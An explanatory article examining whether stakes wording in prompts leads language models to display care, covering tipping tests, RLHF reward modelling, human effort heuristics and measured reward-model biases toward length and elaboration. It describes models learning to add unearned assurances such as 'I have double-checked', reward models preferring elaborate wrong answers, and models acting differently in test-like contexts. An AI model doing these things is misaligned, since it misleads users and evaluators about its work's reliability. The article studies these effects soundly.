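# Do language models learn to look careful when a prompt mentions stakes?

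## Incentive prompts and preference training

An incentive prompt is a request to a language model that adds a statement of stakes, such as a reward, a threat or an emotional appeal, to an otherwise unchanged task. For example, a user who wants a computer program may promise a tip for a good one, or say that a job depends on the result. Although nobody pays the tip, users have reported since 2023 that such prompts produce longer, more structured or more guarded answers than the task alone. One explanation is preference training, in which developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it to give answers that people prefer. If people prefer answers that look careful, this training may teach the model to produce signs of care, especially when a prompt mentions stakes.

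### The tipping tests of 2023 and 2024

The best-known observation comes from a test that the programmer Theia Vogel published on 1 December 2023, after Vogel's joke about tipping ChatGPT led another user to wonder whether a tip would improve the answers. The task was to write a simple image-recognition network in PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. Vogel sent the request alone and with one of three added sentences, which said that there would be no tip, that a perfect solution would earn 20 dollars, or that it would earn 200. Vogel averaged the length of five answers for each version. Mauran reported in *ChatGPT gives longer responses if you 'tip it $200'* that answers were 6 percent longer with the 20-dollar offer than with the request alone, 11 percent longer with the 200-dollar offer, and 2 percent shorter when Vogel ruled out a tip.

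Five answers per condition are very few, because a language model picks its words partly at random and its answers to the same prompt differ in length. Suppose that single answers typically vary by 15 percent around their average (an invented but plausible figure). The gap between two averages of five would then vary by about 9 percent by chance, so a gap of 6 or 11 percent would not be surprising. Vogel would have needed at least 50 answers per condition to tell a true difference of 6 percent from noise. Still, the four averages fell in exactly the order expected if tips work, which would happen by chance only once in 24 tries, so the result is a hint worth following up.

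Length is also a poor measure of quality. A longer answer may include a function that the shorter one left out, or it may just add unnecessary commentary. Many users were complaining at the time that GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, skipped parts of the code they had asked for, so longer answers could well have been better for them. But Vogel measured only length. Windows Central claimed greater accuracy in the title of its article, *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses*, although nobody had measured accuracy.

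Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen (2023), in *Principled Instructions Are All You Need*, published 26 rules for writing prompts. The sixth was to offer a tip for a better solution, and the tenth was to warn the model of a penalty. For each rule, the team collected two answers to each of 20 questions, one with the rule and one without, and human raters compared them. Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows That Offering Tips To ChatGPT Improves Responses* reported a 45 percent improvement from the tip. That seems to be the share of questions on which the answer improved, which would be nine out of 20. The study has no baseline comparison between two answers to the same unchanged prompt. Those answers would also differ, and raters who had to pick one would choose the second about half the time. The paper's opening example doesn't isolate the tip's effect either, because its prompt also asks for a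 simple explanation. Bsharat and colleagues cautioned that their selection of questions was limited and that other raters might judge differently.

Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, tested tip wording from Vogel's post on 11 tasks with short, checkable answers, such as deciding whether a tweet is sarcastic. Extra text doesn't raise the score on these tasks. ChatGPT answered 78.0 percent correctly when the prompt said there would be no tip and between 78.1 and 78.3 percent when it promised one.

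In February 2024 the data scientist Max Woolf wanted a measure on which an answer could not score well just by being long. He asked GPT-3.5 for a story of exactly 200 characters on a deliberately odd mix of subjects. This is hard for a language model because it processes text in tokens, which vary in length, and so has no direct count of characters. Woolf generated 100 stories per prompt and averaged the squared distance of their lengths from 200, so a story 100 characters too long counted four times as much as one 50 too long. The incentives included promises of cash tips, world peace and a proud mother, and threats of fines and death.

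Some incentives reduced the error, including a 500-dollar tip and a 100,000-dollar bonus, and a threat of death did better in capitals than in ordinary type. Woolf then compared the distribution of lengths under each incentive with that under the plain prompt, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check on whether two samples could come from the same distribution. Most incentives produced no reliable difference. Woolf drew no conclusions from the few exceptions, since some phrases will pass by chance if enough are tried. However, the incentives could still have had a moderate effect that the test missed. With 100 stories per prompt, it detects a difference only if, at some length, the shares of stories up to that length differ by at least about 19 percentage points.

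In a second experiment, on quality, Woolf had GPT-4 write one short news article for each of 100 combinations of reward and threat, then score the articles in the role of a newspaper editor. The scores showed no pattern, and one of the best articles came from a prompt with neither reward nor threat. Woolf called the overall result inconclusive, which seems right. The character-count experiment could test whether incentives help one model obey one constraint, but not whether they improve factual accuracy or reasoning. The quality experiment had only one article per combination, so it could not separate the effect of an incentive from random variation between articles.

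The early tests and the models they used are now dated. In *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide to a model released in April 2025, OpenAI told developers that bribes and tips were generally unnecessary, and that the model might give such wording too much weight. The belief that incentives help persisted. MediaPost's *Google's Brin Claims AI Works Better When Threatened* reported in 2025 that Google co-founder Sergey Brin thought models tended to do better under threats of violence. Larger studies that measured correctness disagreed with one another. For example, the 2023 work on EmotionPrompt reported gains from emotional appeals, but tests at Wharton in 2025 showed no strong effects on hard science questions.

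### How preference training works

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of writing. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied the name George W. Bush, then continued with governors, senators and notes on the calendar. Tülu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI trained from such a base model, answered in two sentences.

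Developers train a model partly by imitation, showing it questions with good answers so that it picks up the format. Preference training usually comes next and pushes the model towards answers that people, or models standing in for people, prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The raw material is a comparison. The model produces two answers to one prompt, and a person chooses the better one. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe many others followed. People cannot judge every answer that the later training will generate, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the choices they have collected. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, links scores to choices:

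P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 percent chance of winning. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 percent, and a three-point lead raises it to 95 percent.

Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair of answers is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is the model's score for an answer. This penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point, so pairs where the scores contradict the person's choice change the model most.

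The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a high score means that an answer is likely to be chosen over others to the same prompt, not that it is correct. The data also don't include people's reasons for their choices. A person may choose an answer because it is right, but if the right answers in the data tend to be longer, the reward model can fit the choices partly by scoring longer answers higher. Lambert lists length bias among the known difficulties of RLHF, though the strength of such biases has to be measured.

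With the reward model in hand, developers return to the language model itself. Researchers now call it the policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to answers given a prompt. The policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Pushed too far, this process turns up answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore hold the policy near the reference model, the version from before preference training. They maximise

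average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where x is the prompt and y the answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets the price of moving them.

The ideal solution to this problem multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the reference model produces two answers equally often and one earns one more point of reward, then with β at 0.5 that answer becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the other. Real training only approximates this solution, but the arithmetic shows how a slight preference in the reward model can become a strong tendency in the policy.

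RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert describes a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for results that a program can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. Headings and caveats don't increase that reward unless they help with the result. Developers still use preference rewards too. DeepSeek, for instance, finished training its reasoning model R1 with a round that mixed both kinds. Lambert characterises the preference stage as largely a matter of style, which is also what people noticed when they offered tips in their prompts.

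### Visible diligence

Visible diligence here means the features of an answer that a reader can take as signs of care: length, headings and lists, caveats, and claims to have checked the work. These features don't necessarily make the answer better.

The answer that looks more careful is often better. Lambert compares two answers to a question about sleep. An early model's answer is one sentence about regular hours, caffeine and quiet. The modern answer has headings, a numbered list and advice to see a clinician if the trouble persists, but it also adds usable suggestions such as morning light and a cool room. People have good reason to choose the modern answer, and a reward model trained on that choice learns something true about helpfulness.

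Suppose a user asks how many minutes there are in a day and a half. One answer is "2,160." Another opens with the heading "Step-by-step solution", converts a day and a half into 36 hours, multiplies by 60, notes that the figure ignores leap seconds, and ends with "I have double-checked this result: 2,160." The second answer looks much more careful but is no more correct. The working has some value because a reader can follow it and spot a mistake. The closing assurance has much less, because a model can write it without checking anything. If a third answer kept the layout and the assurance but arrived at 2,060, a hurried judge might still choose it over the bare, correct number.

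This example does not involve a tip, and a general preference for elaborate answers does not by itself explain why a tip should matter. Vogel told Mauran that some reaction was to be expected from a base model, because offers of money probably go with longer answers in places such as bitcoin forums. Vogel was surprised that RLHF had not erased the link. The formula for the ideal policy shows why it might survive. Suppose the reference model chooses between an elaborate and a plain answer, and picks the elaborate one 50 percent of the time without a tip and 60 percent of the time with one. Let the reward model favour the elaborate answer by one point in both cases, with β again at 0.5. After training, the shares are 88 and 92 percent. The tip still multiplies the odds of an elaborate answer by 1.5, as it did before training, although the gap has shrunk from 10 percentage points to about 4.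 Preference training could create or strengthen a link with stakes only if the reward for visible diligence were larger when the prompt mentions them, or if the policy picked up such a link through some imperfection of training.

The effect of incentive prompts may come from preference training, from the base model's training text, or from somewhere else. For anyone who relies on the answers, it matters more whether an incentive prompt makes the work more correct or only adds the heading and the assurance to the same answer of 2,160.

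## Four explanations of what stakes wording does

Reports that models give longer and better answers when promised a tip have four possible explanations. Preference training may have taught the model to display care when a prompt mentions stakes. Alternatively, the model may treat the stakes as a sign that the user wants thorough work, and do that work. The link between stakes and careful prose could also come from somewhere other than preference training. Or there may be no stable link, in which case the reports reflect noise or the quirks of particular models and questions.

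### Learned display

The argument for learned display has four links:

1. People who compare answers prefer those that show signs of care.
2. Reward models absorb this preference and enlarge it.
3. Training passes the preference on to the policy.
4. The policy shows more signs of care when a prompt mentions stakes.

All four have to hold for preference training to explain the effect of a tip.

If claiming to have checked a result raises the score, training will make that claim more common, whether or not it is true. This can happen without the model intending to impress anyone. Some signs of care may still reflect real work. The argument requires only that training rewarded the sign itself, so that the model can produce it without doing the work it normally indicates.

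### Why raters might prefer signs of care

When quality is hard to judge, people often go by how much effort seems to have gone into the work. Psychologists call this the effort heuristic, and it usually works. The review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* points out that paintings and books that took longer tend to be better, all else being equal, although a moment of inspiration can produce something excellent quickly.

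Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues tested the habit in *The Effort Heuristic* (2004). In one experiment, participants rated a poem higher, and thought it worth more money, when they believed the poet had spent 18 hours on it rather than four. In another, participants judged two paintings by the same artist. Half heard that the first had taken four hours and the second 26, and the other half heard the reverse. Both groups tended to prefer the painting that had supposedly taken longer, and self-described art experts relied on the stated hours as much as novices did.

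A further experiment in the paper used pictures of medieval arms and armour. Participants heard that a blacksmith had spent either 15 or 110 hours on the last piece, and saw it in either a sharp or blurred image. The stated hours affected people's judgments more when the image was blurred, presumably because they had less else to go on. Someone choosing between two answers about tax law, or about a bug in unfamiliar code, is in much the same position as the people who saw the blurred image.

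The evidence for the effort heuristic is uneven, however. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues repeated the poem and painting experiments in 2023, with mixed results according to FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a public atlas of replications. The painting result held up, but the poem result did not, and a revised second attempt at the poem experiment was inconclusive. They did not repeat the armour experiment, which matters most here. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, found that the inference from effort to quality also depends on what people believe about good work. Prompting participants to think either that good art takes effort or that it takes talent changed whether they treated effort as a sign of quality. Raters of AI answers may well believe that good answers are thorough, especially if their instructions list thoroughness as a merit, but this will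 vary between groups of raters.

In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) studied a case closer to AI, in which a machine appears to work on someone's behalf. They had 266 people search a mock travel website for the same trip. Some waited between 10 and 60 seconds in front of a plain progress bar. Others waited just as long but watched a changing list of the sites the service was searching and the fares it had found. Everyone received identical results. Visitors who saw the work rated the service's value at 5.36 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar.

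In a second experiment, 118 people used two rival sites, one that returned results instantly and one that made them wait. When the slow site showed its work, 62 percent preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63 percent after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, 42 percent preferred it after 30 seconds and 23 percent after a minute.

In another version, the travel site searched either three sources or 36 and showed visitors the number. Making the search visible raised the perceived value, but the number of sources had no reliable effect. With only 116 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, visitors noticed that the larger search covered more sources, and they seem to have given this little weight.

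Buell and Norton also found a case where visible work backfired. On a mock dating site, some participants watched a 15-second search and then received a match with an unattractive photograph. They valued the service at 2.47, while people who received an equally unattractive match instantly valued it at 3.24. If raters of AI answers react the same way, signs of care help an answer only when raters can't see that it is bad. Models should then learn to show the most signs of care on questions where raters miss errors.

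These websites did not use language models, but *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found a similar effect in votes on chatbot answers. The data came from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. To save money, the site sometimes replayed an answer that the same model had already given to the same question, choosing at random when to do so. A new answer appeared as the model wrote it, typically over about four seconds, while a replayed answer appeared in a fraction of a second.

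Among 265 texts that received decisive votes in both forms, the same text won 57 percent of the time when visitors watched it unfold and 29 percent when it was replayed all at once. In a comparison based on the site's random draw, replays also did worse than other answers to the same question, by about 26 percentage points. Voters described the replayed texts as less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect, although the words were the same.

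Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether voters credited the visible work or found text that appears gradually easier to read. Among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones gained no detectable advantage, which fits both explanations. A policy controls only the words of an answer, not how they appear on screen, so no model could have learned to exploit this effect. The finding is still relevant to preference training because it shows that people's judgments of completeness and correctness can shift a lot when neither has changed.

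By contrast, a policy controls the length of its answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question, along with its explanation, and asked them to estimate the chance that the answer was right. One set of experiments used explanations of three lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the expertise to check the multiple-choice answers themselves. The experiments measured confidence rather than preference, but a rater who finds one of two answers more believable will usually choose it.

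*JudgmentBench* (2026) tried to separate length from quality in people's choices. Its annotators compared outputs that the researchers had designed to differ in quality, and the better outputs were mostly longer too. For 300 comparisons, the researchers rewrote the weaker output to make it the longer one, and annotators judged the new pairs. Annotators had originally chosen the better outputs more often than chance, and the paper estimates that about 66 percent of this excess was associated with length. It cautions that this is not necessarily a bias, since longer work may be better partly because it contains more.

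In ordinary preference data, the tendency to choose longer answers can be much weaker. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the answers people chose were only slightly longer on average than those they rejected. If that is typical, the argument for learned display depends heavily on how training affects a slight preference.

### How a slight preference could grow

A reward model can learn to favour length even if no rater does. Suppose raters care only about correctness and pick the right answer over a wrong one 90 percent of the time, and the right answer is longer in 60 percent of pairs. The longer answer then wins 58 percent of comparisons (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58). A reward model that could measure length but not correctness would fit these choices best by scoring the longer answer 0.32 points higher, even when the longer answer is wrong and the shorter one is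 right.

If the reference model writes the longer version half the time, ideal training with β at 0.1 raises that share to 96 percent. These numbers are invented, and a real reward model can partly distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so length would affect its scores less. But the direction is consistent with a 2024 finding by Eisenstein and colleagues, reported in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length in the preference data.

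The fourth link could come from a larger reward for elaborate answers when a prompt mentions stakes. Let a be the score advantage of an elaborate answer over a plain one after an ordinary prompt, and let b be the extra advantage when the prompt mentions stakes. Ideal training multiplies the odds of an elaborate answer by

e^(a/β) without stakes, and e^((a + b)/β) with stakes.

In this example, the reference model writes elaborate answers half the time, whether or not the prompt mentions stakes, and a is 1 and β is 0.5. If b is 0, the trained policy writes elaborate answers 88 percent of the time for both kinds of prompt. If b is 0.5, the share rises to 95 percent when the prompt mentions stakes.

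Raters could be the source of b. If a prompt says the user's job depends on the answer, a rater may find a short reply careless and mark it down more than they would after a casual question. The policy could also learn the link by generalising. Questions about medicine, law or money often mention what is at stake, and raters probably preferred careful answers to them in many comparisons, with good reason. A policy trained on those comparisons might respond in the same manner to a request for a Python function that comes with a 200-dollar tip.

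Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* that prompts that read like exam questions drew longer reasoning from an open model but brought limited or inconsistent gains in accuracy. They suggest that RLHF and instruction tuning (training on example requests with suitable responses) "have taught models a latent variable akin to 'evaluation context'", meaning something inside the model that tracks whether the situation resembles a test. In the training data, requests to show one's steps, warnings of a review and words of praise probably appeared alongside long explanations, strict formatting and a cautious tone. A prompt with those cues would then bring out all of these features, even if the model is no better at the problem. Stakes wording could be another such cue. Ahmed and colleagues call the mechanism plausible but do not claim to have identified it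 inside the model.

### Better work

Users leave much of what they want unsaid. Someone who asks whether two medicines interact may be settling a quiz question or may be about to give both to a child. If they say a child's safety depends on the answer, a good pharmacist will ask about doses, mention exceptions and check a reference book, and nobody would think this was for show. On this view, a language model likewise treats the stakes as information about the task, and a longer answer is a fitting response.

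The right amount of checking rises with the stakes. Suppose an extra check takes a user one minute to read and prevents an error in one answer out of 100. If an error would waste five minutes, the check isn't worth reading. If an error would waste a week of work, or about 2,400 minutes, the check saves 24 minutes on average. A model that gave the same answer in both cases would therefore serve one of the users badly.

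The preference for longer answers can be sensible for the same reason. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often have good reason to rate detailed answers higher, for example when an explanation comes with supporting evidence. Some users also ask for long answers. If raters rewarded thoroughness because it helped them, preference training could have taught models to do better work when it matters. The learned display and better work explanations can therefore share the same training history, but they differ on whether the added material improves the answer.

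Written steps can also help the model itself. A language model performs a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, which limits what it can work out if it has to answer immediately. If it writes down intermediate results, it can use each one in the next step. Having a model write out its reasoning before it answers is known as chain-of-thought prompting. Ahmed and colleagues cite several studies in which it improved performance on complex problems, and others in which longer reasoning had little connection with correctness, or in which the written steps justified an answer that the model had reached in some other way. Many newer models reason in hidden text first, so they can get the benefit of extra steps without a longer visible answer.

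There is also evidence that wording can change how a model approaches a task. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models the same questions and source material but varied the instructions. They told the models to answer directly, to find the supporting facts first, or to treat the question as a comparison. The instructions changed which evidence the models used and how well it supported their answers. They argue that such changes matter even when accuracy stays the same. But these instructions explicitly described how to work, and none mentioned stakes. A statement that the user's career depends on the answer doesn't specify what the model should do differently.

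One objection is that a model able to give a more correct answer should give it without being offered a reward. A partial reply is that most users want quick, short answers, so training may have taught models to stop early on ordinary requests. This is plausible for a coding task or a legal summary, where an answer can be more or less complete, but less plausible for a multiple-choice question, where a careful answer is no longer than a careless one.

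Accuracy on short questions also doesn't fully measure whether stakes wording leads to better work. A warning that a tax rule changed last year may save the user from a mistake, but a test that scores only the main answer would not count it. The case for better work would be much weaker if stakes wording failed to improve answers on complex, open-ended tasks where careful experts check the whole answer.

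### Another source

The association between stakes and careful prose may come from the ordinary text a model learned from before preference training, as Vogel guessed about tips. People who write that their job depends on something often get long, serious replies, and paid work is usually more detailed than free advice on a forum. A base model would learn this pattern, and preference training might not erase it.

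Another possibility is that the model represents the outcome the prompt describes and acts on that representation. To predict what people write and do, a model needs some representation of what they stand to lose and how they try to avoid losing it. Training as a helpful assistant might connect that representation to the model's own choices, so that a warning about a patient's safety leads the model to look harder for mistakes. If so, the model should make more effort where effort can change the outcome, including in text that no grader sees. This explanation also suggests that harm to a user should have more effect than a tip, because a language model has no obvious use for money.

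### No stable effect

The simplest account is that stakes wording does nothing reliable. People try many phrases, then remember and share the ones that seemed to work. If somebody tests 20 useless phrases using a statistical test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass. The next person may test that phrase alone, with a few questions and one model, and publish whichever comparison looks best.

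Some of the variation may not be noise. Kim and colleagues review a large body of work in which models changed their answers when the prompt changed in ways that should not matter, such as a different format, a different order of examples or some irrelevant text. An incentive prompt also adds text, which may push a model towards the right answer on one question and away from it on another, for reasons unrelated to rewards or threats.

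Such quirks can survive repeated testing. Suppose a phrase raises accuracy by 10 percentage points on half of all questions and lowers it by 10 points on the other half, so its average effect is zero. About one in eight tests with 20 randomly chosen questions would still show an average gain of at least three points. Repeating one of those tests a thousand times would only confirm the gain, because the phrase does help on average on those 20 questions. A researcher would need to test new questions to find out that it doesn't help in general.

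A good control is to add a sentence of similar length that mentions no stakes, such as a remark about the weather. If that changes the answers as much as a promised tip does, the stakes are not responsible. Most early tests used an unchanged prompt for comparison, which cannot separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of adding a sentence.

Those who think stakes wording has no stable effect can cite the Wharton tests and Salinas and Morstatter's study. But both measured accuracy on short-answer questions, where learned display also predicts little or no gain. To show that stakes wording has no stable effect of any kind, researchers also need to find no consistent change in length, format or hedging.

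### What the explanations predict

The table gives a simplified version of each prediction, relative to the same task without stakes wording. "Another source" has two rows because its two variants lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Length of the answer | Accuracy | Hidden reasoning | Models without preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned display | Longer, with more visible diligence | Little or no gain | Little change if training scored only the answer | Little or no effect |
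| Better work | Longer where detail or checks help | Higher where extra work can prevent errors | More steps and real checks | Uncertain, probably a weaker effect |
| Another source: ordinary text | Longer, as in similar human writing | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Effect already present |
| Another source: represented outcome | Longer where it serves the outcome | Higher where effort can change the outcome | More work, tied to the outcome | Possible, but uncertain |
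| No stable effect | Varies by model and question | Varies, with no general gain | Varies, with no general pattern | Varies in the same way |

The predictions about hidden reasoning are tentative because the same network produces the reasoning and the answer, so a habit that training rewarded in one may also appear in the other. Longer hidden reasoning would therefore not rule out learned display. Stronger evidence against it would be extra reasoning that included checks that found and corrected errors.

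Comparisons with base models are difficult too. Researchers have to give a base model examples or a fixed format to get answers from it, and either can affect the length of those answers. If stakes wording lengthened a base model's answers as much as the trained version's, preference training would probably not be the cause. A larger effect after training would be consistent with the model having learned to look careful, but also with it doing better work, since training makes models better at serving users.

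Several of these explanations can be true at once. A single answer to a high-stakes coding request might include both better work, such as a test that catches a bug, and display, such as a closing assurance that adds nothing. A model could have learned a weak link between stakes and careful prose from ordinary text, which preference training later strengthened. A model that represents the outcome and acts on that representation would normally do better work.

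Learned display can also explain changes in length and format even if stakes wording has no stable effect on accuracy. The explanations conflict when they make claims about the same models, tasks and measures. If stakes wording reliably makes answers to a set of questions more correct, learned display alone cannot explain the improvement. If new questions and new models show no consistent change in either correctness or appearance, the other explanations have no effect to explain.

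## Whether reward models favour long and elaborate answers

If preference training taught models to display care, people must prefer answers that show signs of care, and reward models must learn that preference and amplify it. Researchers can test both claims by giving people and reward models the same pairs of answers. The results depend on which sign of care is tested. People and reward models both strongly prefer structured answers. Many reward models score padding and technical vocabulary more favourably than people do, but some newer ones give long answers lower scores.

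### Isolating one feature

*Reward Bias Substitution* reviews studies, from the first uses of RLHF on language models to 2026, in which reward scores tended to rise with answer length. But long answers usually differ from short ones in other ways too, such as how much they cover, so a correlation can't show what the reward model responds to. One solution is to ask a language model to lengthen an answer and change nothing else, but in practice the model changes other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever change it was asked to make. If the longer version then scores higher, the corrected typos may be the reason.

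Their remedy is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o first lengthens a short answer, then shortens the result again. The researchers set the original aside and compare the two rewrites:

effect of length = average of r(lengthened answer) − r(lengthened answer, shortened again)

Here r is the reward model's score. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so the corrected spelling raises both scores and cancels out. Reber and colleagues checked this on film reviews. They added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel, then measured the effect of an opening vowel on the score, which should be zero. With one rewrite, an opening vowel appeared to lower the score, and by more as they added errors, but with two rewrites the estimate stayed near zero.

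When they applied the method to several leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than in a plain comparison of long and short answers. They concluded that length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. This seriously challenges the argument for learned display. However, the method is less reliable for length than for spelling. Errors cancel only if the rewriter makes the same incidental changes in both directions, and with length it may not, because finding material to add is a different task from choosing what to cut.

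### Where people and reward models differ

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to compare reward models with people in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They studied length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For length, structure and jargon, they took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and had GPT-4o write and rewrite the answers. In their example of jargon, an answer about exercise and healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

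They tested four open reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. They also tested three LLM judges, meaning general language models that compare answers on request: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human choice. The comparison uses two measures:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature wins.
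- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority.

Ideally, a reward model's skew matches people's, which need not be 50 percent. Suppose people choose the longer answer in three pairs out of ten, a skew of 30 percent, and a reward model chooses it in six, a skew of 60 percent. Miscalibration could be as low as 30 percent, if the model's six pairs include the three where people did the same, or as high as 90 percent, if they include none of them.

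Reward models chose the structured version in 89.5 percent of pairs, about as often as people did, so they reproduced the human preference without strengthening it. The two disagreed in only about 15 percent of pairs, the lowest figure for any feature. Much of that agreement follows from how strongly both prefer structure. If each independently chose the structured version nine times in ten, they would disagree in about 18 percent of pairs.

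Reward models chose the wordier version in 60.1 percent of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7 percent. With only 100 questions, 60 percent is barely distinguishable from no preference, which is consistent with the small effects that Reber and colleagues measured. The gap arises mainly because people disliked the padding. Reward models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5 percent of pairs and people chose it in 20.9 percent, so the models did not favour jargon, but they penalised it much less than people did. Averaged over all five features, reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of pairs.

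Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how the difference in a feature between two answers correlates with which answer was chosen. The correlation averaged −0.12 over the five features for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so people slightly preferred answers with less of a feature, while the reward model clearly favoured answers with more.

The human figures rest on few judgments. The researchers kept only the 89 of 100 length pairs that had a clear majority, and the wordier version won about 30 of them, or 33.7 percent. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 44 percent. The raters also disagreed often. On a scale that counts a unanimous vote as 100 percent and a two-to-one vote as 67, their agreement on length averaged 72 percent, while random votes would have averaged about 75. The majority vote on a single pair is therefore a poor guide to which answer was better,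 and even an excellent reward model would often have contradicted it. The overall rates are more trustworthy, but random votes pull them towards 50 percent, so people's dislike of padding may be stronger than the 33.7 percent suggests.

The structure result has a different problem. The second rewrite should have removed the structure, but the instruction printed in the paper's appendix is to remove language that agrees with the user. This is probably a copying error, since people are unlikely to have chosen one version nine times in ten if both had the same layout.

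Of the features Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, vagueness comes closest to display without substance. They used 100 questions about research on language technology. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to sound comprehensive by touching on many aspects without detail, then wrote a second version of about the same length that went deeper into one aspect. Reward models chose the vague version in about 61 percent of pairs and contradicted the human majority in more than half. For a question about how researchers had studied clarifying questions in dialogue systems, the preferred answer covered data, methods, evaluation and applications in general terms, while the rejected one explained what particular kinds of model had made possible.

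Three of the paper's authors, who knew what the study was testing, judged the vagueness pairs because the questions needed expertise. The vague answer in the example is also a series of labelled points, a format that reward models tend to score highly anyway. The finding is a good reason to look for the same effect elsewhere, with judges who have no stake in the result. The LLM judges also differed most from people on length and vagueness, so the pattern extends beyond the four reward models.

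### What the training data teach

All four reward models learned from the Skywork collection of roughly 80,000 preference pairs, so their results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of those pairs. When only one of the two answers was structured, the human labellers chose it 65.5 percent of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4 percent of the time. A reward model that scores structure and jargon higher will fit these choices better than one that ignores both features.

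The gap between the 65.5 percent in the training data and the 89.5 percent in the reward models' choices does not show that training enlarged the preference for structure. Answers in the training data differ in many ways at once, so an answer with a list is often rejected for some other reason. The rewritten pairs differ in little besides structure, and people also chose the structured version in about 90 percent of them.

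The same comparison gives the opposite result for jargon. In the training data, people chose the answer with jargon slightly more than half the time, but they chose it only about a fifth of the time when GPT-4o had added the jargon to an otherwise similar answer. A likely reason is that ordinary answers with technical terms often also show knowledge of the subject, which people reward. A reward model that can't fully detect that knowledge will partly reward the terms instead.

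Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite earlier counts that show a similar imbalance in other open datasets, where the longer answer was the chosen one in 56 to 63 percent of pairs. They trained a reward model on the Skywork collection, starting from Google's Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on RM-Bench, a set of questions that each come with a right and a wrong answer. Each answer is written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold type. The benchmark pairs every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one.

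When the two answers had the same style, the reward model scored the right one higher in 70.6 percent of pairs. That figure rose to 87.6 percent when the right answer was more elaborate and fell to 42.4 percent, which is below chance, when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Greater elaboration roughly tripled an answer's odds of winning, whether or not it was right. The drop was larger on everyday chat questions, from 73.2 percent with matched styles to 29.9 percent when the wrong answer was more elaborate. These results are better evidence of a harmful preference than a preference for lists is, because here the more elaborate style led the reward model to score wrong answers above right ones.

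### Newer reward models can penalise length

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some now choose their training data to remove it. The developers of the Skywork V2 reward models, for instance, selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested three Skywork V2 models, another recent one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one that OpenAssistant released in 2023.

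Their test used school arithmetic problems, where an answer can grow longer without becoming more or less correct. A small Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 171 and 184 words. The model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model should pick the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is the original or the expanded version.

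| Reward model | Correct solution at ordinary length | Correct solution expanded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen, 8 billion | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork V2 Llama, 8 billion | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Allen Institute Llama, 8 billion | 81.2% | 56.2% |

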